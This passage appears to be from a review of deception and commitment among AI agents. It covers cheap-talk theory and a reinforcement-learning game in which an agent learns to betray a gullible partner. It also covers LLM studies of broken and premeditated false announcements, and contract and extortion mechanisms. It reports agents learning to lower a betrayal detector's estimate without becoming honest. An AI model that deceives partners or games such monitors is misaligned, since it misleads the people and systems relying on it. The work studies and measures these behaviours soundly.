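- A client who hears "short" knows only that the repair needs between 0 and x hours, and grants the midpoint, x/2. After "long", the client grants (x + 100)/2.
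- A contractor whose repair needs exactly x hours wants x + 10, and must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise, contractors just to one side of the boundary would lie.
- The two grants must therefore be equally far from x + 10, so (x + 10) − x/2 = (x + 100)/2 − (x + 10), which gives x = 30.

The client grants 15 hours if the contractor says "short" and 65 if it says "long". A contractor with a 20-hour repair wants 30 hours. Since 15 is 15 hours off and 65 is 35 hours off, it prefers 15 and truthfully says "short".

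The same method gives the largest number of ranges for any gap between what the two sides want. If the gap is b hours, p ranges are possible only if 2p(p − 1)b is less than 100.

| Extra hours the contractor wants | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish | Client's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 hours |
| 25 or more | 1 (the message says nothing) | 28.9 hours |

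Crawford and Sobel prove that under standard assumptions, the sender in any equilibrium in effect reports only a range. If the parties use the equilibrium with the most ranges, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

In this model, a conflict of interest makes messages vaguer but not false. The client knows the contractor's bias and allows for it, so the client is not fooled on average. An agent that keeps gaining from plain lies must therefore have a partner that does not allow for its bias. Test beds differ in whether they include such a partner.

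As Dean notes, cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are random and the receiver ignores them, so trained agents may never start to communicate. Messages also get their meaning purely from convention, so the names of football teams would work as well as "short" and "long". A designer who wants to count lies must first make sure that the agents give each message the same meaning.

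### Giving a partner directions to food

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) presents a game in which agents depend on one another for directions.

- Each agent has its own small grid, where only it can collect food. Every round, the environment scatters the remaining food at random over all the grids.
- An agent cannot see its own grid. It sees the others' grids and sends each of their owners a message about where the food is.
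- On its turn, an agent searches one square of its own grid. If it finds food, it receives a reward. Otherwise, it becomes hungrier.
- Hunger distorts an agent's outgoing messages.
- The game ends when the food runs out.

Honest directions help everyone. Lying is tempting because food that a partner fails to find may turn up in the liar's own grid in a later round. But lying also hurts the liar, because a starving partner gives unreliable directions.

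In the experiment, a message consists of one number per square, and hunger adds random noise to each number. The noise lies between minus and plus the agent's hunger level, which rises by 0.15 with each missed meal. Suppose that, before noise, the number is 0.4 for the square with food and 0 for the rest. After one missed meal, the correct square's number is at least 0.25 and the others are at most 0.15, so the message still points to the food. After two, the correct number may fall to 0.1 while another rises to 0.3, so the message may point to the wrong square.

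Pittaras defined betrayal so that a program could check for it. The program takes the message before noise is added and finds the square with the highest number. If that square holds no food, the message counts as a betrayal. If noise garbles directions from a hungry but honest agent, they therefore count as an error, not as a betrayal.

This definition includes neither belief nor intention. If the partner's grid has five squares and one item of food, an untrained network that names a square at random will miss the food four times out of five, and each miss will count as betrayal. An agent that sees two items and always sends its partner to the poorer one never commits betrayal by this measure, although it may be keeping the better item for itself.

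Pittaras trained one agent with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for 100,000 steps on grids of five squares. Its only partner was a program that always gave honest directions in a fixed code. This encouraged the learner to use the same code, which made its false messages easy to recognise.

As training went on, the learner betrayed its partner more often and earned more reward per step than the partner did. The rise in betrayal alongside reward is better evidence of learned deception than the level of betrayal, because some of the betrayal could be incompetence. The partner's reward also rose, though more slowly, and its hunger fell, so the learner did not simply starve it. Pittaras attributes the partner's improvement to the learner's growing command of the code.

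The partner could not learn, become suspicious or retaliate, except through the noise that hunger added to its messages. Unlike the client in the repair example, it did not take the sender's interests into account. The experiment shows that a simple learner can learn to exploit a gullible partner, but not how much deception would survive against a partner that also learned.

Next, Pittaras tried to detect betrayal from records of play. He ran the trained agent for 500 episodes and collected 4,982 rows of data, each with 33 features such as hunger, rewards and messages sent. A second neural network then learned to predict which rows contained a betrayal. It clearly beat a baseline that guessed from probabilities, with a macro F1 score of 68.35% against 49.36%, but it was far from reliable. An F1 score combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it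 catches. Macro F1 averages this over both classes, betrayal and no betrayal, so a detector cannot score well just by always choosing the more common one.

The detector failed when Pittaras used it as a penalty. He subtracted its estimated probability of betrayal from the learner's reward, and the agents appeared to learn to bring this estimate close to zero without becoming honest. The detector had learned from an agent with no incentive to hide anything. Once a lower estimate meant a higher reward, training favoured any behaviour that lowered the estimate, whether or not it was honest. Pittaras suspects that the 33 features did not capture deception precisely, and proposes removing irrelevant ones and using sequences of moves. He gives no figures for this part of the work.

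In this game, a designer could avoid the problem by penalizing false messages directly, because the program knows where the food is. Detectors matter when nobody has that information. Sahbane and colleagues tested another approach that depends on full knowledge of the game. Their "shield" checks a policy against the formal definition of deception in every possible situation. During training, it accepts a better policy only if that policy never deceives.

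Both the shield and training that ignores the sender's influence on the receiver produced honest armies in the war game. In a second game, the sender could score only by influencing the receiver's guess. The agent whose training ignored this influence learned nothing, while the shielded agent learned to report truthfully. Both games last a single step and the receiver's policy is fixed. Checking every situation may become impractical in larger games.

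### Language models that announce and then act

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures broken announcements in groups of five language models that play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every model first privately writes down what it plans to do and what it will announce. The models then announce their intended actions in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements. Once all the announcements are visible, each model privately chooses its action. After the round, the models see what everyone did and rate their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. These ratings go into the next round's planning prompt.

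Comparing the three stages gives four categories.

| | Action matches announcement | Action differs from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcement matches plan** | Fully honest | Impulsive deviation |
| **Announcement differs from plan** | Planned to deceive, but kept the announcement | Premeditated deception |

An impulsive deviation corresponds to a sincere promise later broken, and premeditated deception to an insincere promise. The paper is slightly inconsistent about actions that match neither the plan nor the announcement. Its text excludes them from premeditated deception, but its formula includes them. This can matter only in games with more than two options.

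The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All three companies have since released stronger models. Shi and colleagues ran six games with each model on its own, which makes 18 conditions. They also paired the models in mixed groups of five, with one or two agents from one model and the rest from another. Six ordered pairs, three seating arrangements and six games make 108 more conditions, for a total of 126. They repeated each condition 20 times, which produced about 126,000 decisions.

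The table gives the percentage of announcements that models broke when every member of the group was the same model. The figure in brackets, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of those breaches that the model had already stated in its private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: split the bill equally, order cheap or expensive | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
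| El Farol Bar: worth visiting only if fewer than half go | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: catch fish, but too large a total ruins the lake | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one must forgo a gain or all suffer | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Public Goods: pay into a shared fund | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (–) | 25.0 (75) |

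Breach rates ranged from 0% for Claude to 98.6% for Llama, although the paper's conclusion wrongly attributes the whole range to one model. Each model's rate also varied widely, and Llama's ranged from 10.1% to 98.6%. Overall, the models had already stated about 79% of the breaches in their private plans. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where nearly all breaches were impulsive.

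Weakest Link had the lowest average rate. In that game, an agent gains nothing if others overestimate its effort, so honesty benefits everyone, as Crawford and Sobel's result would suggest. The differences between models in the other games are too large for incentives alone to explain.

Broken announcements are not always deception, however. Llama agents playing El Farol had the study's highest rate of broken announcements, almost always saying that they would go to the bar and then staying at home. But they misled hardly anyone, because their average trust in one another was 1.14, close to the bottom of the scale. They also gained almost nothing, earning an average of 0.01 points each, although two of the five could have gone and earned 10 apiece.

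In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements at the same rate but ordered opposite dishes. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each earns 3, and if all order the expensive one, each earns 2. Any single diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost. GPT-5.2 agents announced "cheap", ordered "expensive" and earned 2 each. Llama agents announced "expensive" but cooperated by ordering "cheap", and earned 2.99.

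Honesty did not guarantee cooperation. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but their average payoff stayed at about 2 because they now mostly announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered it.

### When different models play together

Mixing models in the Diner's Dilemma produced large differences in payoff. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. By contrast, a lone Claude agent among GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00, the same as they did.

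Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in how the models interpret announcements. In their view, Llama treats the others' announcements as commitments and responds by cooperating, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This would be an important problem for systems that combine models from different companies, since each model could be internally consistent and still misinterpret the others.

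The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. The payoffs are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive dish and the lone Llama agent ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds among GPT-5.2 agents and 52% among Claude agents. But an agent that simply tended to order the cheap dish would lose the same money even if it ignored the announcements. In all-Llama groups, agents ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced "expensive". Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent's action matched another's announcement, and the lone Llama agent's actions matched the Claude majority's announcements only 55% of the time. Running the game without announcements would distinguish between the two explanations.

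The gaps also vary by game and by the number of agents of each kind. When two Llama agents play with three GPT-5.2 agents, the reported result reverses, and the Llama agents earn 2.85 more. The paper's abstract on the website of ICML, the conference where it appeared, gives a maximum gap of 5.00 points, but the paper's results include a gap of 8.51 in the game El Farol. The text calls the differences in that game minimal. The gap arose because a lone Claude agent visited a bar that the Llama agents avoided. The Llama agents lost nothing by this, since they also earned about 0 when they played only among themselves.

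### Does the written plan explain the action?

The finding of premeditation depends on the private plans. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a plan is text the model produces and may not reflect the process that leads to the action, so they describe the premeditation as self-reported. Park and colleagues give an example of such a mismatch, in which a model explained at length why it had picked a certain suspect in a crime, but measurements showed that it had chosen suspects by race.

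A second difficulty is that the prompts showed the model its own private plan again, both when it wrote its announcement and when it chose its action. A model that tends to stay consistent with the text in its prompt would follow the plan for that reason alone. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The plan may well have influenced the action, but the match between them is poor evidence that the model would have formed the same intention without being asked for a plan.

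*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, had different results. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have since surpassed. The models played single rounds of the same six games without writing plans. Each model read in its prompt what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, then gave its action with brief reasons. The models departed from their supposed announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

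In that study, another model, GPT-5.1, rated how much awareness of deception the models showed in their reasons for 20,428 of these departures. Most models' reasons usually showed little or none, and many did not mention the announcement. But the models had not chosen these announcements, and there were no other players to mislead, so the 56.6% measures how readily a model breaks a promise that someone else has assigned to it. The models departed from their announcements in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, but in only 38.4% of the cases where they would gain at the group's expense.

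Together, the two studies suggest that what a model writes about its intentions depends heavily on when and how the experimenters ask. Experimenters could use Ward's definition to test intention without relying on such text. They could tell a model that nobody will see its announcement, or fix the other players' actions in advance. If the false announcements then stopped, that would be evidence that the model had made them to influence the other players. They could also leave the private plan out of later prompts, or replace it with a different one, and see whether the model's action changed. Whether or not the model intended to deceive, frequent broken announcements are a practical problem for any partner that has to decide whether to rely on them.

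## Commitment: making promises and threats credible

In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, a model could announce one choice and then make another. Even a model that sincerely announced "cheap" could not show that it would later order the cheap dish. This is a commitment problem, in which the parties miss a joint gain because at least one of them cannot make a promise or threat that the others have reason to believe.

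A promise can lack credibility even when both players have all the relevant information. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma know the payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and −1 for the other player) and know that the other cares only about its own score. Row promises to cooperate, but it will still gain by defecting when the time comes to act. Column can work this out in advance, so it correctly expects Row to break the promise.

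Threats have the same weakness. A driver in Chicken may threaten to go straight no matter what, but if the other driver doesn't swerve, carrying out the threat means a crash.

### Devices that bind

A commitment device makes a promise or threat credible. Hard devices remove options, as when an invading general burns his boats so that his army cannot retreat. Soft devices leave every option open but attach a penalty to some of them. Suppose Row promises to cooperate and hands over a deposit of f points, which it loses if it defects. Defecting then earns 3 − f against a cooperator and −f against a defector, while cooperating earns 2 and −1. Row keeps its promise if f is greater than 1. The designer of a soft device therefore has to know how much a player would gain by breaking its commitment.

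Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish commitments by who must agree to them and by whether they depend on what others do.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** (one party binds itself) | A driver in Chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window. | A shop promises to match any competitor's price. |
| **Multilateral** (several parties must consent) | Two firms sign a contract to build a shared warehouse. | Two firms sign a contract under which each pays only for what the other delivers. |

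Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because a party only has to do something that is hard to reverse. Conditional ones are harder, because they tie a party to a pattern of behaviour instead of a single act. Several unilateral promises can together form a joint one. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, American states promise to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided that enough other states do the same.

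### Why "I will if you will" solves the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose Row can bind itself before play, and Column sees the commitment before choosing its own move.

- If Row commits to cooperate unconditionally, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Column defects, and Row ends with −1.
- If Row makes no commitment, or commits to defect, both players defect and get 0.
- If Row commits to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Column cooperates, and Row also gets 2.

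Row therefore chooses the conditional commitment. The unconditional promise leaves Row worse off than making no commitment would. In Baumann's terms, that promise removes Column's fear of being exploited but not its greed.

The commitment device must make Row's move depend on Column's move, so Row has to move second or delegate its move to a machine that sees Column's. If both players move at once and each commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, the commitments are consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they don't determine which one occurs. A commitment could instead depend on the other player's commitment, but that commitment may refer back to the first, which makes the number of possible commitments unlimited.

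Program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, gives such mutual references a definite outcome. Each player submits a computer program, which reads the text of the other player's program and then picks a move. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium without repeated rounds or punishment.

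This is the extreme case of conditional commitment, because the condition covers the partner's whole rule of behaviour and not just one action. It is also fragile, since one extra space in the text makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Researchers have since designed more tolerant programs, which cooperate if they can prove that the other will. A pair of programs that always defect is still an equilibrium. As with Alice's simulation of Bobble's AI, the guarantee holds only if the program a player reads is the one that plays.

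### Learning to make joint plans

Many agents will be unable or unwilling to reveal their code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) studied a commitment device that needs only proposals. Each time step has three stages.

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the joint plan.
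3. If all accept, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes.

Accepting is a conditional commitment, since it binds an agent only if everyone else accepts. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma propose cooperation, accept only plans in which the partner cooperates, and defect if the plan fails. Each gets 2. A player who instead proposes to defect, or proposes cooperation and then rejects the plan, gets 0 because the plan fails and its partner defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, so agents still have to find the better of the two.

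Each agent learns separate policies for proposing, for accepting and for acting when a plan fails. Training is difficult because a proposal's value depends on whether others accept it. Suppose Column proposes to cooperate, and has a 0.8 probability of accepting mutual cooperation but only a 0.1 probability of accepting a plan in which Row defects. If Row accepts either plan and a failed plan leads to mutual defection, proposing cooperation is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to Row, and proposing defection 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. An ordinary learner treats Column as part of its surroundings and has to discover this difference by trial and error. Differentiable commitment learning, the method of Zhu and colleagues, calculates how a change in Row's proposals would change Column's probability of accepting, and includes this effect when it adjusts Row's policy. The method requires agents to have either access to one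 another's policies during training or estimates of them.

An optional penalty discourages plans that would leave any agent worse off than no agreement would. Zhu and colleagues argue that agents lose nothing from this penalty, because they can still reject plans. But it makes a proposer consider other agents' losses, so agents trained with it are not trained to be purely self-interested.

Zhu and colleagues tested small networks trained from scratch, in simple games.

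- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation with a probability close to 1. When no joint commitment was in force, their probability of cooperating fell to about 0. Agents that learned independently, with no commitment stage, ended in mutual defection.
- In a grid game, two agents start at opposite ends of a row of squares. An agent gains one point per step for each square it has advanced and loses two for each square the other has advanced. The agents learned to stay back, while those trained with the comparison methods did not.
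- In a third game, one player can gain 2 at a cost of 1 to the other. No plan for a single round benefits both, but taking turns earns each player 1 point every two rounds. When agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to alternate. Dance Crew with individual rewards would pose a similar problem, but here a player who has had its turn can't refuse to give way.
- In a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 or 10 players, agents trained with the penalty accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time.

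The agents also rejected plans from a partner that always proposed to defect, and then defected themselves. They could therefore protect themselves from bad offers, but they never had to consider whether a partner would keep its word.

### Contracts that move rewards

A joint plan works only if everyone prefers it to having no plan. In Cleanup, a grid game, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns no reward, so a selfish agent will not agree to do all of it unless it gets some reward in return.

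Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents agree on such payments. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward under stated conditions, and the contract takes effect if all the others accept. It is a soft device because agents remain free to choose any action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could require a defector to pay 1.5 to a cooperator.

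| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Both players accept the contract, because it leads to 2 each and rejecting it leads to 0.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all agents see the full state, one agent proposes the contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent would want to change its behaviour at any point in the game, which excludes threats that an agent would not carry out.

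In experiments with 2, 4 and 8 agents, standard reinforcement learning with contracts reached the best total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did worse in larger versions of Cleanup. Christoffersen and colleagues then split training into two phases. Agents first played under random contracts to learn what each contract was worth, and only afterwards learned which to propose and accept. With this method, the total reward in the three more complex games nearly always matched or exceeded that of a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was a two-agent apple-harvesting game, where the agents had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

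The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand and left the agents to choose one number, such as the payment per piece of rubbish. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same two-phase method on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents ended up defecting on each other, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts. Together, the two results suggest that the method's success depends heavily on which contracts the designer makes available.

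### CT-Bench: language models write their own contracts

Language models can draft terms that no designer has listed. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) using CT-Bench, which they based on Colored Trails, a board game for studying bargaining. An earlier three-player version of Colored Trails, the Contract Game, let a customer and two service providers make and break commitments. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that a program using equilibrium strategies did better than people as the customer but worse in one of the provider roles.

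In CT-Bench, two players, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the bottom right. The start and the goal are green, and half of the other squares are red and half are blue. To enter a square, a player pays a chip of its colour. Each player has 2 green chips and 14 chips of its own colour, so it needs the other's help to enter squares of the other colour. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and a player who does not reach it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves and leaves ten chips, for a score of 70, so the highest joint score is 140.

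The 80 boards are of three types. On the 20 independent boards, each player can finish alone. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, each needs two chips from the other. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue cannot.

In the main version, instead of swapping chips, players promise to use their chips for a number of each other's future steps, and a player can break this promise when the time comes. The promise is riskiest near the end, because a player that holds the colour of both squares next to the goal may no longer need its partner once its own route is secure.

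Before the first move, the players can also negotiate a binding contract for up to eight turns. Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds.

- A coded trading contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. The program makes the payments automatically, and a player who has run out of the necessary chips immediately scores 0.
- A natural-language trading contract covers the same kind of deal but consists of the negotiation itself. Another language model reads it at each move and decides whether the contract applies.
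- A points contract transfers up to 20 points from a player who reaches the goal to the other player.

The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and two sizes of Qwen 3 (235 and 30 billion parameters). All four companies that made them have since released stronger models. Each model played only against a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the others played each board once. The table shows averages over the six models.

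| | Share of highest joint score | Both reach the goal | Both do better than alone (asymmetric boards) | Broken promises to pay for a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Coded trading contract | 89% | 79% | 6% | 29% |
| Natural-language trading contract | 75% | 57% | 9% | 33% |
| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 10% | 30% |

Only the coded trading contract clearly raised the joint score. Preventing broken promises does not seem to fully explain the improvement, because models that broke more promises did not consistently gain more. Qwen 3 30B broke 94% of its promises, and the share of games in which both players finished rose from 26% to 68%. Llama 4 Scout broke 53% and gained nothing, while GPT-4.1 broke only 23% and improved from 43% to 76%. Negotiating over particular squares may also have helped models plan a route. An experiment with the same negotiation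 but no enforcement would separate the two effects.

A binding agreement can even hinder cooperation, as the natural-language contracts did on mutually dependent boards. Both players finished in 46% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with coded ones. Both kinds of trading contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them, so they still had to make further deals. They proposed about half as many with natural-language contracts. When models declined a deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts, compared with 74% under coded ones. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as sufficient.

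Deals that benefited both players were hardest to reach on asymmetric boards. Suppose Blue needs one red chip. If Red supplies it, Red ends with 65 points instead of 70, and Blue with 75 instead of 0. A selfish Red should refuse, but if Blue also gives Red 10 points, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65, so both gain. The models rarely found such deals. Coded trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's.

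### Comparing ways to sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared binding agreements with repetition and reputation. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, most of which now have stronger successors. Each model was told to maximize its own points and played in every combination with the others.

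Each game came in a plain version and with the following mechanisms.

- With repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, partners change every round, but players see their new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's past partners.
- With mediation, a player can let a mediator choose its move. The mediator's rule is public and depends on who else has delegated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then amounts to "I cooperate if and only if you do".
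- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed terms, and the players then voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium, although universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Where a mechanism relies on future rounds, those rounds must be likely enough. They leave out cheap talk and the case where one player commits to a strategy that the other sees before moving, because defecting would still be the better move in both.

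In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common and the others die out.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
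| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which explains much of mediation's lower score. Once selection had removed the weaker players, repetition did almost as well as the binding mechanisms, so capable models may not need enforcement if they keep the same partners. Reputation did much worse, and worse still when the models knew more about a partner's history. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record.

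### Threats and the division of the gains

Commitment also gives power over others. Row's promise to match Column's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma gave each player 2, but Row can do better. Suppose Row commits to defect if Column defects, and to cooperate with probability only 0.4 if Column cooperates. Column expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates. Row expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, but the players' combined expected payoff falls from 4 to 2.8. By lowering the probability towards 1/3, Row can push Column's gain as close to zero as it likes.

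Contracts can preserve the total but divide it just as unequally. The proof by Christoffersen and colleagues relies on the proposer charging the others a signing fee equal to their whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row could offer a contract that secures mutual cooperation and charge 1.9 for it. Row would end with 3.9 and Column with 0.1, and Column would still be better off signing.

A party can profit from binding offers even when there is no joint gain to share. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) starts from this game.

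| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Row always does better with bottom, Column's best reply is right, and each gets 10. Now Column makes a binding offer that unless Row pays 3, Column will give Row 2 whenever Row plays top. If Row refuses to pay, the gift makes top the better move, Column replies with left, and Row ends with 6. If Row pays, they still play bottom and right, and Row keeps 7. The promised gift therefore works as a threat, and Row pays. Column gets 13, although their combined payoff is still 20.

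Ramírez and colleagues also simulated agents that learn by repeated play. These agents did not always reach the predicted outcome, and when they did not, an outsider who tried to extract a fee would have done better to make no offer. Extortion is therefore less reliable against learning agents than the theory suggests.

Trained systems face the same incentive. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, study a principal that pays a group of agents a share of their output and learns what share to offer. They warn that a principal trained only on its own reward may settle on contracts that barely cover the agents' costs. This could hurt the principal too, since agents who earn almost nothing have little reason to explore and improve.

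Language models also negotiated unequal terms in CT-Bench. On asymmetric boards, 39% of points contracts gave points to only one player (74% for the Qwen models). Part of the advantage came from information. When GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position and chips, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it could not. Red also made the first offer in every negotiation and secured about 60% of the promised points even on boards where neither side was stronger. Coded trading contracts were more even. On asymmetric boards, about half of them gave each player the same number of squares, so the form of a contract can affect how equally models divide the gains.

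One response is to require consent. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral devices may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. Requiring consent would stop the extortion in the game above, where Row can refuse to pay but cannot stop Column from changing the payoffs. It wouldn't guarantee a fair share, because a party will sign even a deal that is only slightly better for it than no agreement.

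Designers can also limit the terms. Christoffersen and colleagues propose capping transfers, but warn that a cap may reduce the total. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve the problem either, because their theorem no longer holds in that case. Tłuczek and colleagues instead penalize the principal for inequality, and report that it learned to pay agents more equally without reducing overall performance. This helps a designer who controls the principal's training, but not an agent that faces someone else's selfish principal.

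Dafoe and colleagues also argue that if everyone becomes better at coercion, the effects will tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. The game of Chicken is a reason for caution about the first claim, because if both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they have equal power but still crash.

### Does full enforcement still test trustworthiness?

In the games of Christoffersen and colleagues, an agent cannot break a contract, because the contract changes its rewards directly. In those of Zhu and colleagues, the environment carries out an accepted plan. Such environments test whether agents can find good terms, recognise bad ones and agree. They do not test trustworthiness, since an agent that would cheat given the chance behaves just like one that would not. They also do not require trust as Kuipers defines it.

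CT-Bench is more informative because some promises can still be broken. The models broke about 30% of these with or without a contract, so binding some promises did not make the models noticeably more reliable about the rest. But this figure also includes promises that a player could not keep because it had run out of chips, which is a failure of planning rather than honesty.

A designer could measure trustworthiness more directly by making enforcement uncertain. Suppose two players agree to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A referee catches a breach with probability e and imposes a fine of f. Breaking the agreement gains 1 point whatever the partner does, so a purely selfish player keeps it only if e × f is at least 1. With a fine of 4, the referee must catch at least a quarter of breaches. If the referee catches only a tenth, the expected fine is 0.4, and a player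 who keeps its word gives up 0.6 points on average. The designer could lower e step by step to find when each agent starts to cheat. The partners would have to be anonymous and never meet again, or an agent might keep its word only to protect its reputation. Agents can also punish one another without a referee, which researchers have tried in Diplomacy.

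## How the state space grows

A referee can fine a player for breaking a promise only if the environment stores what each player promised. That record becomes part of the state, along with anything else that affects what happens next, such as a partner's secret motives. A small version of the shared warehouse shows how fast these additions enlarge the state space. The warehouse is invented, so its counts are simple arithmetic rather than figures from a published environment.

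### Roles, messages and promises

The warehouse is a grid of 25 cells. No two robots can share a cell, and each robot either carries a shelf or doesn't. Two robots can occupy the grid in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, and each arrangement allows 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of loads, so there are 600 × 4 = 2,400 states. At each step, each robot moves in one of four directions or waits, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions.

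A test of trust needs partners of different types. Suppose each robot is secretly either honest or a saboteur that earns points by delaying the others. Two robots have four combinations of roles, which raises the number of states to 9,600. In general, hidden roles multiply the number of states by the number of possible role assignments. They often increase the number of states less than any other addition. For example, five robots with exactly one saboteur have only five possible assignments.

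Robots need a way to send messages before they can lie. Suppose that with each move, a robot either says nothing or broadcasts one of six promises, such as "I will leave the middle aisle free". Its 5 actions become 5 × 7 = 35, and the 25 joint actions of two robots become 1,225. For five robots, the number of joint actions rises from 3,125 to about 52.5 million, or to about 2.5 × 10²⁰ if each robot can send a different message to each of the others. With free text, a single message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can take 10⁶⁰ forms, although most of them are nonsense. But messages add to the state only if the environment keeps them after delivery.

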